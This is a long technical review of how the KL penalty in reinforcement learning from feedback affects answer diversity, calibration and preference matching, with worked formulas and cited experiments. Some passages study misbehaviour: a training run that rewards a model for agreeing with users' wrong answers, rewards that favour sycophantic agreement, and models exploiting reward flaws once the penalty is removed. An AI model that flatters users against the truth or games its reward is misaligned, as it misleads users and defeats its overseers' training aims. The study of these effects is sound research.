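A second experiment trained a smaller Qwen model on open-ended requests with a learned reward model. The table compares MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm. The last row shows results with the reversed penalty, KL(reference, policy), which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's.

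| Model | Quality, by a second reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

Ordinary training made answers more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. MARA made the wording still more varied but did not restore the variety of meaning. The gain in functionally distinct answers is clearest with the reversed penalty, but even there it is only about twice the margin of error.

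The third test used chemical language models, which write molecules as strings, to find many molecules that a simulation predicts will bind strongly to a target and be practical to make. MARA found more of them than REINVENT, a leading method, in all four comparisons, but only two of the differences (4% and 12%) were statistically significant. MARA's molecules did not cover more structural families, and in one comparison REINVENT's covered significantly more (67 against 59).

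These results are consistent with a target that gives every acceptable string the same probability. If one idea has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first idea gets 99% of the total probability. Taken literally, this target would also favor long answers, because there are far more acceptable long strings than short ones.

### Reference proportions or equal shares?

Giving correct answers equal probability helps diversity most when the reference model strongly favours some of them over others. Suppose it produces one correct solution 99 times as often as another. Ten draws in those proportions include both solutions about 10% of the time, compared with 99.8% when the two are equally likely. In Dymetman's five-answer example, equal probabilities would raise the chance that three draws produce all three passing answers only from 19% to 22%.

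The comparison changes when the right answer is unknown. Suppose a problem has two candidate solutions, which are right with probabilities 90% and 10%, and a system draws candidates independently until a check accepts one. It needs 2 draws on average whether it draws them in those proportions (0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1) or equally (0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.5). Drawing the likelier candidate 75% of the time reduces the average to 1.6. The best shares for independent draws are proportional to the square root of each candidate's chance of being right, so neither target is ideal. A system that kept track of rejected candidates would need 1.1 draws on average, which supports Christiano's view that independent samples are a poor way to get several attempts.

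Splitting probability equally also discards the reference model's evidence about quality. If D is really worth −5, an even split between C and D gives an average true value of −1.5, compared with 1.65 for the filtered model with the same threshold. MARA's bonus is largest for the rarest answers that pass, which are also the ones a faulty test is most likely to have accepted by mistake.

The better target therefore depends on the test. If a reliable check accepts a small number of distinct outcomes, as when a scientist wants every hypothesis that fits the data, equal shares are reasonable. If the test misses things that the reference model captures, such as whether a derivation is sound, its proportions are worth keeping. (For questions of opinion, a third candidate is the share of people who hold each view.)

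### Variety with and without the penalty

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined how each stage of RLHF affects the variety of a model's output, measuring variety in wording, content and logical relations separately. In slides about the work, Kirk and Mediratta report that RLHF produced less variety than tuning on example answers, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because RLHF also adds the reward.

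Varying the penalty gives more direct evidence. *SuperHF* (2023) tested penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.5 in a related method that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. Without a penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar answers. At 0.35, its answers were almost as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that strengthening the penalty increased variety more than raising the sampling temperature during training. Adding a novelty bonus at the same penalty increased variety further without lowering the reward model's scores.

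In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tracked the decline in diversity during training. They trained a one-layer Transformer to find paths between pairs of points in a 100-point network, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the number of different paths kept falling until the model produced only one per pair. Further training then reduced accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but made more mistakes in training, and a larger penalty increased both effects.

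Expected reward cannot explain why variety fell after accuracy reached 100%, since any mixture of valid paths earned the same reward. In this setup, training raised the probability of every valid path the model sampled, even when all its paths were valid. Some paths got ahead by chance, and Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that from then on the expected distance from an even spread never shrinks. Algorithms such as GRPO subtract the average reward first, so they do not reinforce the sampled answers when all of them pass.

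### Success in many attempts

Researchers who train models with verifiable rewards (automatic checks) often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *The Choice of Divergence* that pass@k frequently gets worse while pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, improves.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 but lower its pass@10 if it makes the model reliable on some questions and unable to solve others. For example, a reference model with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89%. A tuned model that always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest scores 70% on both.

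With a yes-or-no reward, the KL-regularized optimum never has a lower pass rate than the reference model on any question, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k and every β. If a trained model's pass@k falls below the reference model's, training has missed the optimum. On questions outside the training set, the cause may be poor generalization, because training never applied the reward there.

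*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, a model gave fewer different final answers than before, even on questions where all its answers so far were wrong. At the KL-regularized optimum, wrong answers to a question would keep the relative proportions they had before training, because they all get the same reward. The paper's explanation is that the loss of variety on questions the model has solved spreads to those it hasn't.

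Some training objectives favor less variety among correct answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied self-distillation, where a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. The copy favors answers similar to the one it saw, which is usually a typical one. Even perfect optimization can therefore increase the share of correct answers that are already common. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation kept only one group at every penalty strength, while GRPO kept both with any positive penalty. On science questions, self-distillation had higher accuracy on the first attempt but gained less from further attempts.

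### How equally good answers drift apart

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse follows from maximizing expected reward. They consider a model that chooses among several outcomes and follows the gradient of expected reward, with no penalty. The log odds of outcomes 1 and 2 then change at the rate

p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

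where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Two equally good outcomes have the same advantage. As long as the model still makes some mistakes, that advantage is positive, so the likelier of the two pulls further ahead.

The equation is correct for this kind of update, but the paper goes too far in concluding that the objective makes collapse inevitable. Expected reward does not favor either of two equally good outcomes, so the drift comes from how the gradient steps work. The drift also slows as mistakes disappear. With two good outcomes and one bad one, the equation implies that the odds eventually grow with the square root of training time, whereas the paper suggests exponential growth. The result also doesn't apply to the KL-regularized optimum, because a KL penalty changes the objective.

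Their experiment on a grid shows the drift. Two destinations had the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only 7 to the second. A policy that spread its probability evenly over those paths would reach the first destination five times as often as the second. A policy trained using GRPO, with an entropy bonus to encourage variety, ended up going to the first almost every time, although it had found both early in training.

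Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied the loss of whole solution methods. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, every standard algorithm they tested eventually lost accuracy abruptly, even with a KL penalty. They define a strategy as a group of answers that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, and found that these groups roughly match recognizable solution methods. They prove that, for any fixed β, the KL-regularized optimum over strategies concentrates on one strategy if the reward gap between the best and the next best is large enough.

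This result depends on treating each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. The filtered model keeps the successful attempts from each, so it uses the better method 60% of the time. But if a model can choose its method and cannot tell in advance which attempts will fail, its best policy uses the better method with odds of exp(0.3/β) to 1, which is about 10¹³ to 1 at β = 0.01.

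The same objective can therefore have a varied optimum for an ideal model and a collapsed one for a limited model. Dymetman found the same problem in networks too simple to represent the filtered model. Real language models can probably predict some of their failures, which would put them between these extremes.

### Other penalties and corrected rewards

Li, Zhou and colleagues blame the usual direction of the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. They recommend reversing the penalty or using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. Both discourage the policy from giving up any of the reference model's answers. On mathematics and database queries, they report that both pass@1 and pass@k improved. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar diagnosis and add a term to GRPO that pushes the probabilities of the sampled answers toward shares proportional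 to an exponential of their rewards. This raised solution quality on hard optimization problems from 40.1% to 43.9% of the benchmark's standard, but that figure does not measure variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the direction is the main problem. If a model can represent the target exactly, minimizing the divergence in either direction leads to the same distribution, so what matters is the target itself. Reversing the penalty changes the target to

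π(y) = β p(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number just large enough to make the probabilities sum to 1. This target also keeps equally rewarded answers in their reference proportions, and it also concentrates on the highest reward when β is small.

The two targets still differ in how quickly the other answers lose probability. With β = 0.001 and two answers that have equal reference probabilities but rewards 0.1 apart, the usual optimum gives the lower-scoring answer a probability of 1 in 10⁴³, while the reversed penalty gives it about 0.5%. By GX-Chen and colleagues' standard, 0.5% is still a collapse, but the answer would have a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 128 attempts. The reversed penalty could therefore improve pass@k without making good answers equally common. However, the outcome would still depend on training, and Huang, Xu and Li saw accuracy collapse with a Jensen–Shannon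 penalty too.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch, which cancels the advantage of being common. This amounts to maximizing Σ r(y) log π(y), which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. With a yes-or-no test, all passing outcomes are equally likely, as with MARA. The rule is less suitable for learned rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary. Rewards of 1 and 2 would give probabilities of 33% and 67%, but adding 10 to both rewards would change the probabilities to 48% and 52%.

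The table shows the share of valid solutions that each algorithm found on puzzles with a known, finite set of solutions. Both algorithms used a KL penalty.

| Task | GRPO | With rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit the data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit the observations | 9.5% | 61% |

The method counts outcomes rather than wordings, so these large gains are in the variety of ideas. It needs enough samples to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and with groups of four answers instead of sixteen, it found only 18% of the causal diagrams. Someone also has to decide which answers count as the same outcome, which is easy for a diagram but hard for an essay.

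The paper also reports large gains in chemistry, but its baseline looks weak. On one task, REINVENT found a single qualifying molecule in 5,000 evaluations, while the paper's method found 1,478. When GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, it found 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations, so the setups must have differed in some important way.

Huang, Xu and Li try to preserve several solution methods during training. Another language model suggests four methods for each training problem, and the policy trains on all of them. A penalty discourages any method's probability from growing by a larger factor than the others', relative to the model before training. The penalty therefore preserves the methods' original proportions rather than making them equally likely.

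Suggesting methods to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and adding a balancing penalty raised its accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best standard algorithm, and raised pass@128 by 32.6 percentage points. Suggesting the methods without the penalty helped little or not at all, and adding an ordinary KL penalty to GRPO left accuracy at 43.3%. Reference proportions can therefore be a useful target even when an ordinary KL penalty fails to reach them.

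Another option is to change the reference model. *SAGE* argues that staying close to the usual reference can concentrate learning on already dominant reasoning patterns, but that removing the KL penalty can let models exploit flaws in the reward. It instead reshapes the reference to encourage less common approaches where several seem plausible.

### Variety among adequate answers

Random text is extremely varied but useless, so in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety among answers of adequate quality. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specified the input but not what the program should do, and drew 32 programs per prompt from pretrained and tuned versions of Llama models. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without errors and returned something. Two valid programs counted as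 the same if they gave identical outputs.

By this measure, tuned models were more varied than pretrained ones, and models trained with reinforcement learning were more varied than those tuned only on examples. This is because the more varied models produced many more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models tuned on examples. For instance, a model that produces 28 valid programs out of 32, half of them repeats, still offers more choice than one that produces 8, all different.

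Preference tuning also affected different kinds of variety differently. It made the code itself more uniform, although the range of valid behaviors grew. In stories written for 100 creative prompts, the tuned models' wording was more varied than a pretrained model's, but their ideas were more alike, as rated by a language-model judge. After adjusting for quality, the tuned models' ideas were more varied.

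The size of these gains depends on the definition of adequate quality. Running without errors is a low bar, and a stricter one could change the comparison. The pairwise score for programs also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so a model that repeated one working program half the time and failed otherwise would score about 0.5 out of 1.

The study compared released models, so it doesn't show what the KL penalty contributed. But if validity were the only reward, the KL-regularized optimum would make every valid program more likely than under the reference model. On average, it would therefore produce more distinct valid programs in any number of draws, and its valid programs would be no more repetitive than the reference model's.

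## Calibration and disagreement among people

Users have little need for varied answers when a question has one right answer, but they can still use the spread of a model's probabilities to judge how far to trust the answer they get. The spread can also show how opinion is divided on a question with no right answer. Even if the reference model gets these spreads right, the formula for the optimum shows that a penalty for departing from that model usually doesn't preserve them.

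Researchers use the word calibration for three different properties:

- Answer probabilities match accuracy. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of 1,000 questions, about 700 of those answers are right.
- Stated confidence matches accuracy. When a model writes that it is 70% sure, it is right 70% of the time.
- Output shares match a target. If 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, 60% of the model's suggestions are coffee.

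A model can have one of these properties without the others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text. Users therefore rely on stated confidence, while answer probabilities matter mainly to researchers and to software that can read them. Suppose a model writes "probably A" every time A has a 70% chance of being right. Its stated confidence is sound, but it answers A 100% of the time, so its answer probabilities look badly overconfident. Christiano's ideal model would behave this way without misleading anyone.

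### How the optimum sharpens confidence

Suppose a calibrated reference model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%. Suppose also that 70% of labelers prefer A, because they have the same evidence as the model. A reward model that fits these labelers perfectly gives A a reward that is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which is exactly the log of the reference odds. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of this gap over β, so the new odds are

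(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β) = (0.7/0.3)^(1 + 1/β)

The odds rise from 2.3 to 5.4 at β = 1 and to about 11,000 at β = 0.1. The table shows the results of the same formula for other starting points.

| Reference probability of A | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% | 98.9% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

In the third row, A is still right only 70% of the time, so the optimum is overconfident at both settings. The reward model predicts the labelers exactly, so it is not the cause of the overconfidence. If we treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, the optimum counts the same evidence twice at β = 1 and eleven times at β = 0.1.

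### What a higher temperature can undo

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two answers to the power 1/T, so in this example a temperature of 1 + 1/β (2 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1) restores the reference probabilities exactly. The most likely answer is the same at every temperature, so a system can use the sharpened model to choose an answer and the higher temperature to estimate how likely that answer is to be right.

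This works because the reward gap is proportional to the reference log-odds on every question. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and that the model's only information about which answer is right is its 70% estimate for A. The expected reward gap is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 99.2% of the time, and a temperature of 5.7 would restore 70%. On a question where the model starts at 99%, the right temperature is only 3.1, and using 5.7 would give about 93%. No single temperature corrects both questions, although a curve fitted to questions with known answers could.

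A reward that favors an answer for reasons unrelated to its truth does more damage. Suppose labelers reward agreement with the user, so B earns 2 more reward than A when the user wrongly believes B. At β = 1, the probability of A falls from 70% to 24%. Raising the sampling temperature moves it toward 50%, but the wrong answer remains more likely.

Correcting calibration with temperature is also harder in long answers, because developers apply the temperature to each token. A setting that corrects the choice between two claims also makes clumsy or nonsensical words more likely. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the damage to calibration after RLHF varies, and trained a small predictor to choose a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks.

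Temperature also has little effect on how confident a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested models at their maximum temperatures and found that they were still more likely to express certainty than doubt.

### Calibration before and after tuning

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse.

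Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a version trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. In the two-answer example, that temperature would undo the sharpening at the optimum for β = 0.67. Sharpening would explain why one temperature worked on all three tests, though the match doesn't prove that it caused the miscalibration. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

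According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), the pretrained model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and later training reduced its calibration significantly. The report doesn't compare different KL penalties, so it doesn't show whether the penalty limited the loss of calibration.

A result from medical exam questions looks more favorable. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. But overconfidence is harder to detect on questions that a model usually gets right, because even complete certainty would have overstated GPT-4's accuracy on those questions by only 7 percentage points.

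In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why training on prediction should produce calibrated answers, even when the same answer can be worded in many ways. They group sampled texts by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and treat the most common answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better by making every wording of its top answer somewhat less likely on those questions. A model is provably perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would improve its predictions. Pretraining should find these improvements if they are easy to learn. For that, the model needs a good estimate of its own likely answers before it writes the first token. This claim about pretraining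 is a conjecture with partial proofs.

The theorem's adjustments multiply probabilities by an exponential factor and rescale them, as the KL-regularized optimum does to the reference model's probabilities. If the reference is calibrated and the reward always favors its top answer, the optimum raises confidence on every question without raising accuracy, so it is miscalibrated at every β, although the error shrinks as β grows.

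Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question, using two mathematics datasets and two factual ones. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but many models tuned to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

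In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after tuning on example answers, which is still a form of prediction, but became significantly miscalibrated after DPO. DPO aims at a KL-regularized optimum, so the KL penalty in its objective was not enough to preserve calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that calibration was worst after DPO.

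Pretrained models are not always calibrated. When pretrained models reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in other answers. The models were underconfident, so sharpening their output distributions somewhat would have improved their calibration. The theory also doesn't guarantee calibration on questions that people commonly get wrong, because a good predictor of human text reproduces human misconceptions.

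### A training run that rewarded agreement

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to agree with wrong answers. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting, and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language. Training ran for 750 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

Sahoo measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. This difference is not statistically significant, despite the paper's title. A model tuned on correct answers to trivia questions scored 0.099.

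Sahoo ran no version without the KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty preserved calibration. Calibration may have held because the original model already resisted agreeing with wrong answers, or because the training was short. The test also used ordinary exam questions rather than conversations in which a user proposes an answer, so it could miss overconfidence that appears only when a model agrees with someone.

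Evidence about the newest models is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Can closeness protect calibration?

A penalty strong enough to protect answer probabilities would prevent most other learning. On a two-answer question, raising one answer's probability from 70% to 84% uses only 0.06 nats of KL divergence, and raising it from 70% to 100% uses 0.36. A policy can therefore lose all useful information about its uncertainty on a short question and stay well within the 6 or 10 nats allowed in the early OpenAI story tasks.

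Rewarding single answers for being right doesn't solve this, because the best policy for such a reward always gives the more likely answer. But a reward can also score the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model states a probability c that its answer is right, and loses (c − 1)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% loses 0.21 on average and claiming certainty loses 0.30. Stating the true probability always minimizes the expected loss, so this reward favors honesty without a reference model.

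In this case the KL penalty can preserve the reference model's overconfidence. Suppose the reference model claims certainty three times as often as it states the honest 70%. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.09 in expected reward multiplies the odds of stating 70% by only 2.5, so the optimum still claims certainty more often. At β = 0.01 it multiplies them by about 8,100, and the optimum almost always states 70%. Lowering β therefore makes stated confidence more accurate with this reward, although it made answer probabilities worse in the earlier example.

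Ordinary preference rewards may discourage honest hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that an OpenAssistant reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, statements with expressions of certainty 0.8, and hedged statements −1.9. At β = 1, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged statements makes the odds of a hedged statement over a plain one about 360 times lower than under the reference model. Developers who want honest hedging would have to reward it explicitly.

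For longer texts, a single percentage may be less useful than wording that gives readers accurate expectations. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated predictions, and they base a training method on this definition. Their target does not include similarity to a reference model.

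A team can also keep the pretrained model and use it alongside the tuned one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model to correct a tuned model's confidence without labeled answers. With Gemma-3-12B as the pretrained model, this reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21% to 7%, even though Gemma is much smaller and comes from another company. Better-calibrated pretrained models gave better corrections. The calibration of pretraining is therefore worth keeping, but it can be kept in a separate model from the one that answers users.

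### When labelers disagree

A split among labelers may reflect real differences in taste or values. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that in that case a model should give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. It shows that the KL penalty generally prevents this, even with a perfect reward model.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the optimum multiplies the reference odds by 1.5^(1/β).

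| Reference split between A and B | β | A's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 60% |
| 60/40 | 1 | 69% |
| 90/10 | 1 | 93% |
| 10/90 | 1 | 14% |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 98% |

Only the first row matches the population. Even if the reference model already has the right proportions, the optimum moves away from them at any β, because it sharpens opinion shares just as it sharpens confidence. With the 90/10 reference, no β gives a match, since A's share never falls below 90%. A 55/45 reference would match at a β of about 2, but that β would be wrong for other questions. The optimum matches every split only if β = 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability.

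Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a minority preference virtually disappears. A small β can cause this, as in the last row, and so can a reference model that strongly favours one answer. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models before reinforcement learning and found that the models usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

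They suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. If so, the reference proportions that the penalty preserves are often unrelated to how many people hold a view.

### A regularizer that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues ask what the designers could add to the reward so that the best policy matches preferences. Let the addition be some function R of an answer's probability π under the policy. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be equal for all answers. Matching requires each answer's probability to be proportional to exp(r), which means that r = log π plus a constant. Together these conditions give

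R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant

The left side is the derivative of πR(π), so we can integrate and divide by π:

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants add the same amount to every policy's total, so they don't affect which policy is best. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. Designers should therefore maximize expected reward plus entropy, with entropy weighted at exactly 1. This is also the KL-regularized objective at β = 1 with a uniform reference model. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing KL with other common divergences doesn't remove the influence of the reference model.

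The method produced barely readable text when used directly. The average perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a measure of how improbable its tokens are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary KL-penalized training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and nearly all are meaningless. Even if each meaningless string scored 50 points less than a good answer, together they would be about 10²⁵ times as probable as that answer. The reference model had been keeping the text coherent, as in the early story tasks.

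Their solution applies the entropy term to answers that have a probability of at least α under the reference model, and the ordinary KL penalty to rarer ones. The model's probabilities then match preferences among answers above the cutoff, but which answers those are depends on the reference model. In the example with a 90/10 reference, a cutoff of 0.05 includes both answers and gives the correct 60/40 split. A cutoff of 0.3 excludes B, and A's share becomes 94%, slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty.

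Xiao and colleagues tested the method on a general dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They sampled two answers per prompt and measured the KL divergence between the policy's preference and the reward model's. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

| Method | Divergence from reward model's preferences | Perplexity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.8 | 108 |
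| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.1 | 227 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.6 | 254 |
| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.7 | 256 |

The best setting reduced the divergence by about 29%, and the smaller model improved by 41%. But 1.57 nats is still far from a match. A policy that always chose one answer would have the same divergence if the reward model assigned that answer a 21% chance of being preferred. The answers also more than doubled in length, perhaps because each additional token gives the policy another chance to add entropy.

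Like MARA, the method treats each wording as a separate answer. If opinion A has ten times as many acceptable wordings as opinion B, the policy produces text expressing A 94% of the time instead of 60%. To match the opinions of a population, designers have to group texts by the opinion they express, as Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning.

Designers who know the proportions they want can train for them directly. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from distributions specified in the prompt. They tested two versions of the training, one using the correct probability of every possible next token and the other using numbers drawn from the distribution. Both typically reduced the error to between a quarter and a half of its original size, including on kinds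 of distribution absent from training.

The effect carried over to requests such as naming a random city, where the range of likely first tokens grew ten- to a hundredfold. Some models became worse at arithmetic. For opinions, this approach would need a target from survey data or some other source, since a prompt about politics doesn't specify how the public is divided.

### Where matching people is desirable

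Xiao and colleagues would require a model to match the split in people's views only on questions that have no single right answer and depend on opinion or preference. They give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. A model standing in for those customers should reproduce the split.

But a manager who asks the model once would learn almost nothing from one random customer's choice. Reporting the split in every answer would be more useful, as the weather service does when it reports a 70% chance of rain. The model then needs calibrated estimates of public opinion, but its answers don't have to vary.

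Matching the distribution of users' preferences isn't the best way to please individual users either. If 60% of users want coffee, 40% want tea, and the model can't tell them apart, always suggesting coffee satisfies 60% of them, while suggesting each drink in proportion to its popularity satisfies only 52%. Asking each user would be better than both. The case for matching is stronger when the combined output of many conversations matters, as with story ideas or character names. Millions of identical suggestions would make culture more uniform even if each user was satisfied.

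Matching the distribution of labelers' preferences could be dangerous on questions of safety. If 5% of labelers preferred an answer with instructions for making a weapon, a model that matched them would give those instructions one time in twenty. Restricting the method to matters of taste avoids this, but someone has to decide which questions those are, and a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't show this. A 60/40 split trains it the same way whether people have different tastes, see little difference between the answers, or make mistakes.

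When labelers split 60/40, the right response depends on whether they disagree about a fact or a matter of taste. Suppose the question is factual and each labeler is independently right 60% of the time. The majority of 101 labelers is then right about 98% of the time, so a model should be nearly certain of the majority's answer. The KL-regularized optimum with a 50/50 reference and β = 0.1 also gives that answer about 98% of the time. For a question of taste with the same split and reward gap, that optimum gives the answer that 40% of people prefer only about 2% of the time.

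## Helpfulness and the practice of dropping the penalty

A user who asks for a proof or a working program wants it to be right, and hardly cares how likely the reference model was to write it. Staying close to the reference model still helps somewhat, because that model writes fluently and has many skills that the reward doesn't measure. But the penalty also discourages good answers that the reference model seldom gives. Since 2025, many developers who train models to reason have removed the penalty.

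### How much reward a rare answer needs

Suppose the reference model finds a certain proof once in a million attempts, and all its other answers share the same lower reward. At the KL-regularized optimum, the model finds the proof half the time if the proof's reward is higher by β log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β.

With a learned reward model, that gap corresponds to how often labelers prefer the proof. At β = 1, they would have to prefer it by a million to one. At β = 0.1, they would need to choose it only 80% of the time, and at β = 0.01, only 53%.

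An automatic check fixes the reward gap between right and wrong answers at 1. The table shows how often the optimum passes this check for three reference models.

| β | Reference passes half the time | Reference passes 1% of the time | Reference passes once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 22% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

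Below β = 0.05, the penalty barely lowers the optimal policy's score, even on very hard problems. So if a real run with β in that range scores worse than a run without a penalty, the penalty must have slowed training or led it to a policy other than the optimum.

Removing the penalty doesn't make the rare proof easy to learn either, because the policy learns only from answers it samples. If it draws 16 answers to a problem on each of 1,000 visits, the proof has about a 1.6% chance of ever appearing, unless practice on other problems has made it more likely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pretrained model that never samples a successful answer gets no reward to learn from. The starting model therefore limits what training can find, with or without a penalty.

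### Recipes without the penalty

DeepSeek showed with its R1-Zero model that reinforcement learning on checkable problems could teach a pretrained model to reason at length, without any example answers. DeepSeek used a KL penalty, but several groups that set out to reproduce the result left it out, and they gave different reasons.

Liu, Chen and colleagues treated the KL penalty as a hedge against a learned reward model becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. They reasoned that a rule comparing the final answer with the known solution doesn't lose accuracy this way, so they set the penalty's coefficient β to zero. This also saved the memory and computation that a reference model needs. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours of training on eight processors.

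*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. This is close to saying that the starting model is a poor prior for the task. The argument doesn't show that the movement is harmless, and a hedger would worry most about a policy that has moved far.

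DAPO's model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, against 47% for DeepSeek's recipe on the same 32-billion-parameter pretrained model, with half the training steps. These figures don't isolate the penalty's effect. The researchers' first attempt with plain GRPO scored 30%, and they attribute the improvement to five changes other than dropping the penalty. The largest gain came from skipping problems that the model always or never solved.

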